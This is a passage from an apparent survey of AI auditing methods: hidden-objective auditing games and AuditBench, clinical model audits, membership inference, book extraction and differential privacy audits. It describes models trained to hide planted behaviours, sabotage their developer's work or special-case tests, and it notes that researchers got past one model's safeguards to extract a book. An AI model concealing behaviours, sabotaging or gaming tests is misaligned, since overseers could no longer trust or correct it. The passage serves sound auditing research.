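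Three of the four teams found the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the successful teams relied on samples of the training data, and that the team without such samples failed. The samples probably helped because the invented documents spelled out the flaws. After reading a few, a team could guess the objective and test the guess by asking the model for a recipe or a statistic and checking for the oddities. Without the documents, a team had to work out what dozens of small, seemingly unrelated oddities had in common. But one failure among four teams is weak evidence that access made the difference, since the teams may also have differed in skill.

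When Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2% of samples revealed something about reward-model flaws. When they had it continue a passage describing an assistant in the third person, 11.4% did. At the lower rate, about 250 samples give a 95% chance of at least one such hint. Hints are therefore easy to produce, but a team that doesn't yet suspect reward models still has to recognise one among hundreds of other samples.

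Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a rerun of the game with AI agents in place of people, which allowed many attempts from the same starting point. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early idea, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Tools for inspecting the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning. The agents may succeed less often on a new case, because the researchers had developed them on the same game.

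The two sampling tricks that had produced hints from the original model produced almost none from its public replica. The replica's makers then examined it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature was active when the replica exploited the flaws. But the makers already knew the objective, and they were unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

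### AuditBench

Testing tools on one model can't show which work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and their co-authors built 56 models. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to have one of 14 behaviours each, with four models per behaviour. The behaviours range from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers also trained every model not to confess its behaviour when asked, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

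The investigator is an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the target model and, in most configurations, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if a model judge finds the planted behaviour among them. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool. None of the 13 configurations included training data, so the results show what an evaluator might achieve without it.

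With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three black-box tools let it write the opening words of the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, or give the model plain text to continue. These tools made no difference when the agent wrote each prompt itself (34.5% to 35.0%). In the scaffolded versions, a second language model writes and sends a varied batch of prompts, then returns the results to the agent. Success rose to 51.6% for opening words, 53.2% for user messages and 58.0% for plain text. All three tools need more control over the format than an ordinary chat window gives.

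White-box tools read or alter a model's internal activations. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same concealment training. On models with the stronger training, they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points. Across all 56 models, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

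Success often depended more on how the researchers had planted a behaviour than on the tool. Scaffolded text continuation succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents. The hardest targets had learned it from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. On these, the tools had an average success rate of 22.2%, and none beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

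More information sometimes made the agent worse by leading it to bad hypotheses. One white-box tool altered the target model's activations to make it more honest, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Another tool supplied summaries of conversations between an automated tester and the target. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to test ideas from the summaries.

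Even with good evidence, the agent did not always form the right hypothesis. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. The sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a hypothesis against the evidence but hard to generate the right one.

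A model's outputs can suggest a behaviour that the evaluator had not thought to test for, as happened with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. The agent rarely found this behaviour by chatting, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the scaffolded tool had the model write user messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different AI companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The invented users resembled those in the training conversations, so the agent had learned something about the hidden training data from the model's outputs.

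AuditBench does not measure how often an agent reports a behaviour that the model does not have. Every target model had a planted behaviour, and an agent was not penalised for nine wrong guesses if its tenth was right.

### A clinical audit through queries alone

Many hospital models return a number rather than text, which makes them easier to search. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could find flaws in models that predict what happens to patients after a stroke. They trained four kinds of model on the records of a large trial to predict each of two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months. They made three flawed copies of each of the eight models. Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which were flawed.

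Astra had a single tool, a calculator that ran its code and returned the model's predictions for any patients it cared to invent. It could not see the weights or the training records. The predictions were in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a risk p, so lowering a prediction by 1 turns a risk of 50% into 27%. Each flawed model had one of three kinds of flaw:

- **An under-predicted group.** The model's prediction was 1 too low for patients with a certain combination of features, such as women with a particular loss of vision.
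- **A reversed risk factor.** Something that raises the risk, such as age, lowered the prediction instead.
- **An implausible step.** The prediction jumped by 1, up or down, at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before entering the trial.

Astra found the planted flaw in 23 of 24 models (95% confidence interval 80% to 99%), with the same result in all three runs on each model. It missed the smallest of the reversals. In one model, the flaw affected only the 1% of patients who were unconscious, and Astra still found it. A random sample would have included few unconscious patients, but Astra could invent as many as it needed.

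Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check against the models, 60% failed the test they had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described something the model did, but the effect was below the test's size threshold. Nearly all of these small effects were steps in the predictions of models built from decision trees, which move in steps by design. Liu and Yang could not find the reported problem at all in 15% of the checkable reports. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models. When a model had a planted flaw, Astra almost always listed it first, but the first problem it listed for a clean model was often one that Liu and Yang could not find.

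An evaluator with query access can check each of these reports with more queries. It is harder to tell whether an odd pattern is an error, because that depends on patients as well as the model. Of the 601 unexpected relationships Astra listed in the clean models, only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs.

The audit was also less open-ended than the language-model games. Liu and Yang asked Astra to list flaws of the same three kinds they had planted. A short script they wrote using the same knowledge and a list of established risk factors found all 24 flaws. The audit therefore doesn't show how well Astra would do if nobody told it what kinds of flaw to expect.

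### What deeper access added

Liu and Yang gave Astra the weights of only two models, both clean. Astra's written summaries of how these models computed risk were about as accurate with the weights as without them. That comparison can't show whether the weights would help an auditor find a flaw.

In another experiment, reported in *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained a small network on simulated patient records that omitted many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying relatives home. The network learned to predict too low a risk for this group. Astra identified the group in all three runs where it had the network's weights and in all three where it could only query the network. Queries were therefore enough to reveal a fault that came from the training records, at least when Astra was told to look for groups with unexpected risks.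 On a network trained on complete records, Astra raised one false alarm in six runs, and it had the weights in that run.

| Experiment | Searcher | Result with less access | Result with more access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks game, from Shah and colleagues | Four human teams | The team without samples of training data failed | Three teams succeeded, relying on those samples |
| AuditBench, from Sheshadri and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 agent | 35.5% with chat, 58.0% with the best scaffolded tool | White-box tools about level with chat on average |
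| Simulated patients, from Liu and Yang | GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 3 runs with queries alone | 3 of 3 runs with weights |
| Stroke models, from Liu and Yang | GPT-6 Astra | 69 of 72 runs with queries alone | Not tested on flawed models |

These results don't support a general ranking of access levels. Internal access helped the agents in the rerun of the Marks game and the lie detectors that Goyal, Cen and Ho trained, but it added little in AuditBench or the clinical tests. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of AuditBench's white-box tools. Training data has been the most successful source of hypotheses, but the evidence comes from a single model whose training documents described the answer.

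### Planted and natural behaviours

A planted behaviour gives researchers a known answer to score against, but it may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model, whereas a behaviour that emerges from ordinary training may be more spread out. The training documents can also make a planted behaviour easier to find. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that, because of quirks in the documents, models trained to accept an invented fact often revealed it when an auditor asked whether they held any surprising beliefs.

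Natural behaviours may also be easier to find than planted ones. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a behaviour deliberately trained into a model may be harder to detect than one that arises by accident. A planted behaviour may also be too weak to find. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 Qwen-based AuditBench models, and only seven showed their behaviour clearly enough to pass. The main AuditBench results, however, come from the Llama versions, all of which showed their behaviour more than the original model did.

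Kane and colleagues also studied behaviours that nobody had planted. One version of Qwen sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. They saw no sign of this with their ordinary test prompts, and other researchers had found it only through a large automated search for prompts. Kane's group trained the model a little further on examples of the behaviour, updating only 5% of the weights in a small add-on to the model. This produced 64% of the effect of updating the whole add-on. The same kind of training had no effect for two behaviours that the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. Training seems to strengthen a behaviour faster when the model already has it.

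With this method, the evaluator doesn't need to guess what triggers a behaviour, but must still guess the behaviour itself, because someone has to write the examples. The method also requires fine-tuning. Kane and colleagues suggest that developers could adapt their existing fine-tuning services so that outsiders could run the test without seeing the weights. They have not yet measured how often the test misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

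The clinical results carry over to language models even less directly. The stroke models take 25 inputs, 21 of them yes-or-no, and return one number. Those inputs form only 300 pairs, so a program can try every pair on thousands of invented patients. For a language model, there are 10^80 possible sequences of just 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Nearly all of them are nonsense, and someone has to interpret the text that comes back. Liu and Yang suggest that their simulated networks may have been easier to probe because the networks had few inputs and their predictions changed smoothly. The flaws in the stroke models were also large, and the only one Astra missed was small.

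### What a failed search can show

When an evaluator asks a model randomly drawn questions and finds no unsafe doses, they can put an upper bound on the true rate. An open-ended search that finds nothing gives no such bound, because the evaluator may have seen the behaviour and not recognised it. It shows only that this evaluator, with these tools and this much time, did not find a problem. That result is more reassuring the more often the same search succeeds when there is a problem to find.

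Let h be the chance that the search finds a behaviour that is present, and f the chance that it reports one in a clean model. After a search that reports nothing,

odds that the behaviour is present = earlier odds × (1 − h) / (1 − f)

Suppose the behaviour has a 50% chance of being present and the evaluator checks every suspicion well enough that f is zero. A failed search would lower that probability to 44% on AuditBench's hardest models, where h was about 22%, to 39% with chat alone across all the models, and to 12% with the best tool on the easiest models, where h was about 87%. Evaluators don't know which of these groups a commercial model most resembles. The success rates also apply only to behaviours like the 14 in the benchmark, and nobody can measure h for kinds of behaviour not yet imagined.

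A search can also find evidence that the summary leaves out. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own auditing process on five models. They had trained three to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and the other two were harmless. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations and a report on each model. The reports and average scores clearly identified only one saboteur. The other two had explicitly stated their intent to sabotage in some conversations, but these were easy to miss among thousands of other transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour.

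A researcher who read the highest-scoring conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours. Anthropic can therefore treat a clean result from this process as some evidence against open sabotage, if a person reads the highest-scoring conversations. But the test involved only three saboteurs and one human auditor, and none of the models had been trained to conceal its behaviour.

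## Inferring from a model's answers what it was trained on

In AuditBench, an agent inferred something about a model's hidden training conversations from the users that the model invented. An evaluator can also start with a particular record, such as a patient's notes, a novel or a test question, and judge from the model's behaviour whether that record was in its training data. This is called membership inference. Evaluators use it to look for contamination, authors use it to learn whether a company used their books, and privacy researchers use it to measure how much a model reveals about the people in its data. Researchers call these tests "attacks" because a snoop could use the same methods.

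### How a membership test works

Training a model on a passage tends to make it predict that passage slightly better than a similar one it hasn't seen. A membership test uses this difference to decide whether a passage was in the training data.

1. **Score the record.** If the evaluator can see the probability p that the model assigns to each token, the usual score for a record of L tokens is the average log-probability, (1/L) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens). A higher score means that the model found the text easier to predict.
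2. **Compare with a reference.** Some text, such as a standard legal disclaimer, is easy to predict even when it is new. The evaluator can correct for this by subtracting the score from a second model that has not seen the record. A cheaper correction divides by the record's size after compression. Another method, Min-K%, looks only at the least likely tokens, where general fluency helps least.
3. **Apply a threshold.** The evaluator calls the record a member of the training set if its adjusted score is high enough. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more members.

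Researchers usually report an AUROC, which here is the probability that a random member scores above a random non-member.

Scores of this kind require grey-box access, because the evaluator needs the probabilities the model assigns to the words in the record. Probabilities for the words the model generates are not enough. Most commercial services return only text, so an outsider has to sample the model repeatedly to estimate how likely it is to produce the record.

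### Tests that need only text

Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, test whether a record was in a model's training data by giving the model the first half of the record and sampling 50 or 100 continuations. They compare each continuation with the real second half, for example by measuring how much of the real half consists of word sequences that also appear in the continuation. They combine the similarity scores into one number, such as the highest score, and apply a threshold to it.

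The method did well on BookMIA, a set of excerpts from 100 books, half of them famous and half published after 2023. It separated the two halves with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.91 on three versions of GPT-3.5. On WikiMIA-24, a set of Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and after March 2024, it reached 0.83 on GPT-4o. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what these models trained on, so the researchers presumed that the older texts were in the training data.

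A long continuation soon departs from the record, and after that its words reveal little about whether the model knows the original. SimMIA, which Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, introduced in January, avoids this by sampling one word at a time. At each position i, the evaluator gives the model the record's true words up to that point, samples the next word several times, and measures how close in meaning the samples are to the real word. This gives a score s. The evaluator then repeats the process with a prefix P in front, made of texts that the model is known not to have seen. The prefix tends to disrupt predictions more when the record is a member, so the test uses the ratio

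SimMIA score = −average over i of s(word i | P, earlier words) / s(word i | earlier words)

*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, September 2026) proposes WPMIA, which uses similar samples to estimate the log-probability of the whole record. A sampled word counts fully if it matches the real one and partly if it is close in meaning. The evaluator makes three estimates: LL₀ with nothing in front of the record, LLₙ with known non-members in front, and LLₘ with known members in front. The membership score is (LLₙ − LLₘ) / LL₀.

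Both groups tested commercial models on WikiMIA-25, which Yi and Li built from Wikipedia events. Events added in 2015 and 2016 are presumed members of the training data, and those added from March to September 2025 are non-members. They used 120 of each, cut to 32 words. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Model | SimMIA, run by Yi and Li | SimMIA, rerun by Niu and colleagues | WPMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
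| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.867 | 0.605 | 0.663 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.741 | 0.782 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.757 | 0.833 | 0.910 |

The two SimMIA results for Claude Haiku 4.5 differ by far more than the choice of 120 records per group would explain. The service may have changed between the runs, or the research teams may have set up the test differently. Either way, an evaluator should not rely on a single published score for a commercial model.

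WPMIA also needs many queries. With ten samples per word and three versions of the context, a 32-word record takes about 960 queries. Probabilities help a lot if the provider reveals them. When Yi and Li added the log-probabilities of the sampled words, SimMIA's AUROC on GPT-4.1-mini rose from 0.853 to 0.937.

A more serious difficulty is that WPMIA needs examples of texts known to be in the training data (members) and texts known not to be. In a test on an open model, Niu and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some of their 14 examples. The AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.80 with two wrong labels and to 0.49, about chance, with six. Correctly labelled examples from an unrelated source, computer code, gave only 0.57. An evaluator who cannot see the training data has to guess which texts are members, although artificial examples did fairly well, at 0.75.

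Evaluators can also quiz the model. In *Pop Quiz Attack*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 write four multiple-choice questions about each record and classified the record as a member of the training data if the target model got at least two right. The average AUROC was 0.873. However, they had fine-tuned the target models on the member records shortly before the quiz, and a model is much more likely to remember a small, recent dataset than one document among billions. The pass mark is also low. If each question has four options, a model that guesses will get two or more right on 26% of records.

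### What a positive result is worth

Half the records in these benchmarks were in the model's training data. In practice, an evaluator may be searching a large collection in which very few were. Even a test with a low false positive rate would then be wrong about most of the records it flags.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 candidate documents were in the training set, and a test detects 20% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. It flags 20 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members. Only 20 of the 119 positive calls, about 17%, are right. In general, if π is the share of candidates that are members, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate,

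share of positive calls that are right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

WPMIA detected 42% of members on average across the three commercial models, at a false positive rate of 5%. At those rates, 89% of its positive calls would be right if half the candidates were members, but only 8% if 1% were. The evaluator therefore needs to estimate the share of candidates that are members before interpreting a result, which is also hard to do when the training data is hidden.

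### Differences of date and topic

This calculation assumes that the published detection rates measure membership, but many of them may not. Researchers who can't see a model's training data usually treat old texts as members and texts written after its training as non-members. The two groups then differ in date, topic and style, so a test can tell them apart without detecting any memory of the text.

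Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, demonstrated this with a classifier that only counts the words in each text and never queries a language model. On WikiMIA, the predecessor of the Wikipedia sets above, it separated "members" from "non-members" with an AUROC of 0.99, mostly by using years such as 2014 and 2023. On BookMIA it scored 0.94, helped by formatting differences such as "didn't" versus "did not". Both scores were higher than those the datasets' creators had reported for their membership tests.

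The researchers then used the Pile, a public training corpus whose creators had set aside some documents at random, so its members and non-members come from the same sources and period. After they removed near-duplicates, the published tests had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.54 on a model trained on the Pile.

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, showed the same error more directly. They replaced WikiMIA's older articles with Wikipedia text from the Pile's held-out set, which the target models had not trained on. Min-K% still ranked this text above the newer articles, with an AUROC of 0.7, so it was misclassifying older text as training text.

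The objection also applies to the newer text-only methods. The two groups in WikiMIA-25 are more than eight years apart. The prefixes may make this worse, because a passage about 2025 could make a text about 2016 harder to predict whether or not the model has seen it. Yi and Li and Niu's group also report good results on a version of the Pile's random split from which other researchers had removed non-members that shared many seven-word sequences with the training data. But this filtering left unusual documents behind, and Meeus and colleagues' word-counter separated the groups there too, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.86.

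Hallinan and colleagues tried to reduce differences in topic and date by comparing old and new versions of the same Wikipedia summaries. GPT-4o's AUROC fell from 0.83 on an easier set to 0.55 on this one. The researchers interpret the low scores of newer OpenAI models as a sign of better privacy protection, but GPT-4o's high score on the easier set suggests that much of the earlier success came from differences in topic and date. The harder set may understate how much the model memorised, though, because an edited summary shares much of its wording with the original.

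### How well the best attacks work

The tests may have failed on random splits because they were weak. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) examined this by running LiRA, one of the strongest known attacks, at a scale that few others have the computing power to match. The attacker trains many reference models on random halves of a dataset, so that each record is in the training data of some models and missing from the others. The attacker then compares the record's scores from the two groups and checks which group the target model's score fits better.

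The researchers trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, and used 128 reference models for each attack. LiRA beat chance, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 when the target models had trained in the usual way, with one pass through an amount of text suited to their size. The largest model's score was 0.553. Repeating the training data made it easier to detect which texts a model had trained on. A small model that went through half the data twice had an AUROC of 0.744, compared with 0.620 for one that saw all of it once, and ten passes raised another model's score to 0.797.

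An outsider could not run this attack on a commercial model, since it requires knowledge of the model's design and training distribution, and enough computing power to train it many times. Hayes and colleagues therefore regard their results as an upper limit on what less demanding attacks could achieve in the same setting. Commercial models are far larger and may have been trained on popular pages many times, so the limit may not apply to them exactly. Even so, a score of 0.9 from a text-only test that needs little computation is a reason for suspicion.

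### Random hold-outs and tests of whole datasets

Membership tests can provide valid evidence if the records included in training were chosen at random rather than by date. Meeus and colleagues recommend that developers set documents aside at random before training, which takes little effort if planned in advance. Data holders can write a set of unique passages, called canaries, then publish a random selection and keep the rest for comparison. Researchers inserted canaries into the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion weights. One test that used a reference model had an AUROC of 0.54 for canaries repeated 10 times, 0.62 for 100 repetitions and 0.70 for 1,000. The method is sound, but it has difficulty detecting passages that appear only a few times.

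If it is too late to randomise, an evaluator can compare texts from just before and just after a model's training cut-off. Meeus's group did this with scientific papers from February and March 2023. On these papers, the word-counter did little better than chance (0.53), and so did the membership tests. The evaluator has to know the cut-off date and find enough texts close to it.

Another remedy is to test a whole collection of records at once. Suppose members score a tenth of a standard deviation higher than non-members on average. This difference is nearly useless for classifying a single record, with an AUROC of about 0.53. But if the records are independent, the difference between the averages of 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members has a standard error of only 0.045 standard deviations, so a gap of 0.1 would be more than twice the standard error.

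Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues propose, relies on this. An author who suspects that a developer trained on their published work supplies some of it, along with comparable unpublished writing, such as drafts. An arbiter with access to the probabilities from the developer's model runs many membership tests on half of each set and fits a simple model that learns which tests are informative for this kind of text. The arbiter then applies the simple model to the other half of each set and tests statistically whether the published work scores differently from the unpublished writing.

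With about 1,000 passages, the method distinguished training data from held-out data in every part of the Pile tested, at p < 0.1, and gave no false positives when comparing two held-out sets. These comparisons used random splits. If an author's drafts serve as the held-out data, they may differ from the finished work in ways unrelated to training, and those differences could produce false positives.

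Two later papers adapt the idea to models that return only text. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) presents a method that does not need the model's probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) has the evaluator fine-tune the model on part of the suspect collection and measure how far its answers on the rest shift. The shifts were significantly larger for collections that the model had originally trained on. The evaluator needs access to a fine-tuning service, but not to the model's weights.

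### Extracting the text itself

If a model writes out a long passage of a book when given only the opening words, that is much stronger evidence that it was trained on the book than a statistical score is. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial systems for this in August and September 2025. They gave each model the start of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. They measured success as the share of the whole book that the model reproduced in near-exact matches of at least 100 words, in the right order.

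Researchers recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, both of which complied with a plain request. They recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only after getting past its safeguards. GPT-4.1 also resisted at first, and they recovered only 4.0% before it refused to continue after the first chapter. These figures come from the best single run for each model, and the settings differed between models, so they can't be used to rank the companies. Most of the experiments on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers had mainly chosen books that an open model was known to have memorised.

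Researchers without access to a model's training data have extracted text from the model that matches passages in a book. They argue that the matches are too long to have occurred by chance, so the model must have memorised the text and therefore trained on it. This shows only that the extracted words were somewhere in the training data. They could have come from a copy of the book or, for short extracts, from quotations elsewhere.

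For less obvious cases, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) adds the condition that the probability of the output must exceed a threshold set on similar text from outside the training data. This is because a model can repeat a passage from the prompt, and it may reproduce predictable text that it was never trained on. An evaluator who cannot see the training data would have to find similar text that is certainly not in it, which is also the difficulty in membership inference.

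Fine-tuning can make a model reproduce text that ordinary requests do not bring out. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, once fine-tuned to expand plot summaries into full prose, reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) points out that the basic effect was already known, since earlier researchers had used fine-tuning to recover pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT.

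### When nothing comes out

Extraction can fail for many reasons even when the text was in the training data. GPT-4.1's 4.0% reflects the point at which it refused, and it may have memorised much more. A filter can block the output, or the evaluator may have used the wrong prompt. Chatbots also tend not to continue a passage as standard extraction methods require, because their developers trained them to hold conversations.

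Models train on a great deal of text that they do not memorise. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a passage was in a model's training data. Even if the model memorises 10% of its training data and the evaluator can extract every memorised passage, failing to extract this one lowers that probability only to 47%.

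Hayes and colleagues tested the link between membership inference and extraction on one of their own models, whose training data they knew. Of the 1,000 records that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. They then estimated how hard it would be to extract each of the 713 by prompting the model with the record's first 50 tokens. For the easiest record, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of the model producing the next 50 tokens. An evaluator relying on extraction would almost certainly have found none of the 713.

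Successful extractions mostly involve famous books, which appear online in many copies. A patient's notes or a private message may appear in the training data only once, so the high figures for Harry Potter are weak evidence of how easily such a record could be extracted.

### Tests that expose the data they examine

Suppose a hospital trains a model only on the records of patients with HIV. Anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data then knows that person's diagnosis. An accurate membership test on this model would breach privacy, whoever ran it. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that people could use their method to probe for private texts, and want it restricted to authorised audits and controlled research.

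The evaluator also needs a copy of the record to test, and often similar records for comparison. A published novel is easy to get, but getting medical notes or typed messages means someone must hand over the data that the arrangement is meant to protect. Extraction can reveal text that the evaluator did not already have, but the evidence is then hard to share. Ahmed and colleagues released full comparisons for only two books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, both out of copyright, and an evaluator who extracted someone's medical history could not publish it as evidence.

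Membership tests reveal less when a developer protects individual records well. Differential privacy limits how accurately any test can distinguish records that were in the training data from those that weren't, so researchers also use membership tests to check a claimed epsilon. If a test does no better than chance, the evaluator can't tell whether the record was absent, the privacy protection worked or the test was weak.

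Testing a whole collection eases the conflict somewhat. A privacy guarantee of epsilon for one person weakens to k times epsilon for a group of k people, so a test can detect that the developer used a thousand people's records without revealing whether any particular person's were among them. In Maini's scheme, the arbiter would need to see those records but could limit its report to the result of the statistical test.

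## Testing a claim that training was differentially private

A developer who trains a model on private records may claim that the training satisfied differential privacy with a certain epsilon. Outsiders can test this claim with a privacy audit, in which an evaluator runs membership attacks on the model, or on the program that trained it, and checks whether they succeed more often than the claimed epsilon allows.

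### Clipping, noise and accounting

Ordinary training proceeds in small steps. At each step, the computer takes a batch of examples and calculates each example's gradient, the change to the weights that would most reduce the model's error on that example. It then moves the weights by the average gradient. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and leave a lasting trace in the model.

The standard remedy is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C down to length C, which is called clipping, and then adds random noise in proportion to C. For a batch of B examples with gradients gᵢ, each step moves the weights by a multiple of

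(1/B) × [Σ min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ + σC z]

Here z is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise and σ sets how much is added. Because no example can contribute more than C, the noise can hide whether any one example was used. Every step still reveals a little, so a program called a privacy accountant calculates the total epsilon from the noise level, the batch size and the number of steps.

That total covers only the data that went through this procedure. Developers often start from a model trained in the ordinary way on public data and use DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on private records. The epsilon then applies only to the fine-tuning records, not to anyone in the earlier data.

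The proof also assumes that the code implements the mathematics exactly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) notes that researchers have found bugs in many implementations, some of which broke the guarantee completely. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), Cebere, Erb and colleagues examined 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations. They had the source code, so they could run each program on two datasets that differed in one record and force the noisy steps to return the same results both times. If anything else differed between the runs, private data had leaked into a part of the program that should not depend on it. They also checked whether one record could change a calculation by more than the program assumed. They stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so there may be more.

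An evaluator without the source code has to look for signs of such bugs in the trained models.

### From an attack's errors to a bound on epsilon

Suppose the evaluator can train models on a dataset with or without one canary, and has an attack that looks at a model and answers "in" or "out". The true positive rate (TPR) is how often it answers "in" when the canary was there, and the false positive rate (FPR) is how often it answers "in" when the canary was not. The definition of differential privacy applies to any set of possible results, including the set of models for which the attack answers "in". For that set, the inequality becomes

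TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

which rearranges to

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

This holds for every attack, and a better attack gives a higher bound. The same argument applied to "out" answers gives ε ≥ ln((TNR − δ)/FNR), where TNR and FNR are the true and false negative rates. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) takes the larger of the two bounds, or zero if both are negative.

The evaluator only has estimates of these rates, so a valid bound uses a lower confidence limit for the true positive rate and an upper confidence limit for the false positive rate. If each limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the bound holds with 95% confidence.

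Suppose the lower limit on the true positive rate is 0.30, the upper limit on the false positive rate is 0.02, and δ is small enough to ignore. Then ε is at least ln(0.30/0.02) = ln 15, or about 2.7. If the developer claimed an ε of 2, the true positive rate could be at most e² × 0.02, or about 0.15. That is below 0.30, so the audit refutes the claim. If the developer claimed an ε of 8, the limit would be e⁸ × 0.02, or about 60, which rules nothing out because no rate can exceed 1. The audit doesn't confirm that claim either, because the true ε could be anything from about 2.7 upwards, including values far above 8.

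A better attack would not have settled the matter. With an upper limit of 0.02 on false positives, even an attack that caught every canary could show an epsilon of only about 3.9. Showing a larger epsilon takes many trials, because the tester must establish that false positives are very rare. Liu and Xiong (2025), in *UniAud*, calculate that an attack with no errors in 1,000 trials can demonstrate an epsilon of at most 5.6. By the same arithmetic, looser claims would take far more error-free trials to refute, about 11,000 for an epsilon of 8 and more than four million for SwiftKey's target of 14.

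Evaluators can collect the trials in several ways, which need different amounts of help from the developer.

| Audit | What the evaluator needs | What the audit tests |
|---|---|---|
| Many runs | The training program and the computing power to run it hundreds or thousands of times | The program |
| One run | A say in the training data, to add randomly chosen canaries | One training run |
| Observational | The finished model, training records with their labels, and a second model that predicts those labels | Protection of the labels |
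| Zero-run | The finished model, with some records known to be in its training data and some known not to be | The finished model |

### Many training runs

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited a new training method whose inventors reported 98.9% accuracy at recognising handwritten digits with an epsilon of only 0.21. The canary was a digit with the wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in one corner. The researchers trained 100,000 models on the standard digit dataset and another 100,000 on the same data plus the canary. Their attack classified a model as trained on the canary if its error on the canary fell below a threshold, which they had chosen using separate models.

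The attack labelled 4,922 of the models trained with the canary as "in", along with 174 of those trained without it. It missed 95% of the models trained with the canary, but it produced so few false positives that the bound was 2.79, more than ten times the claimed epsilon. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence.

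They traced the fault to the noise, which was too small by a factor of 4,096, the batch size. The program divided each example's contribution by the batch size before clipping it, then also divided the noise by the batch size. They knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes. Correcting the noise made the model much less accurate.

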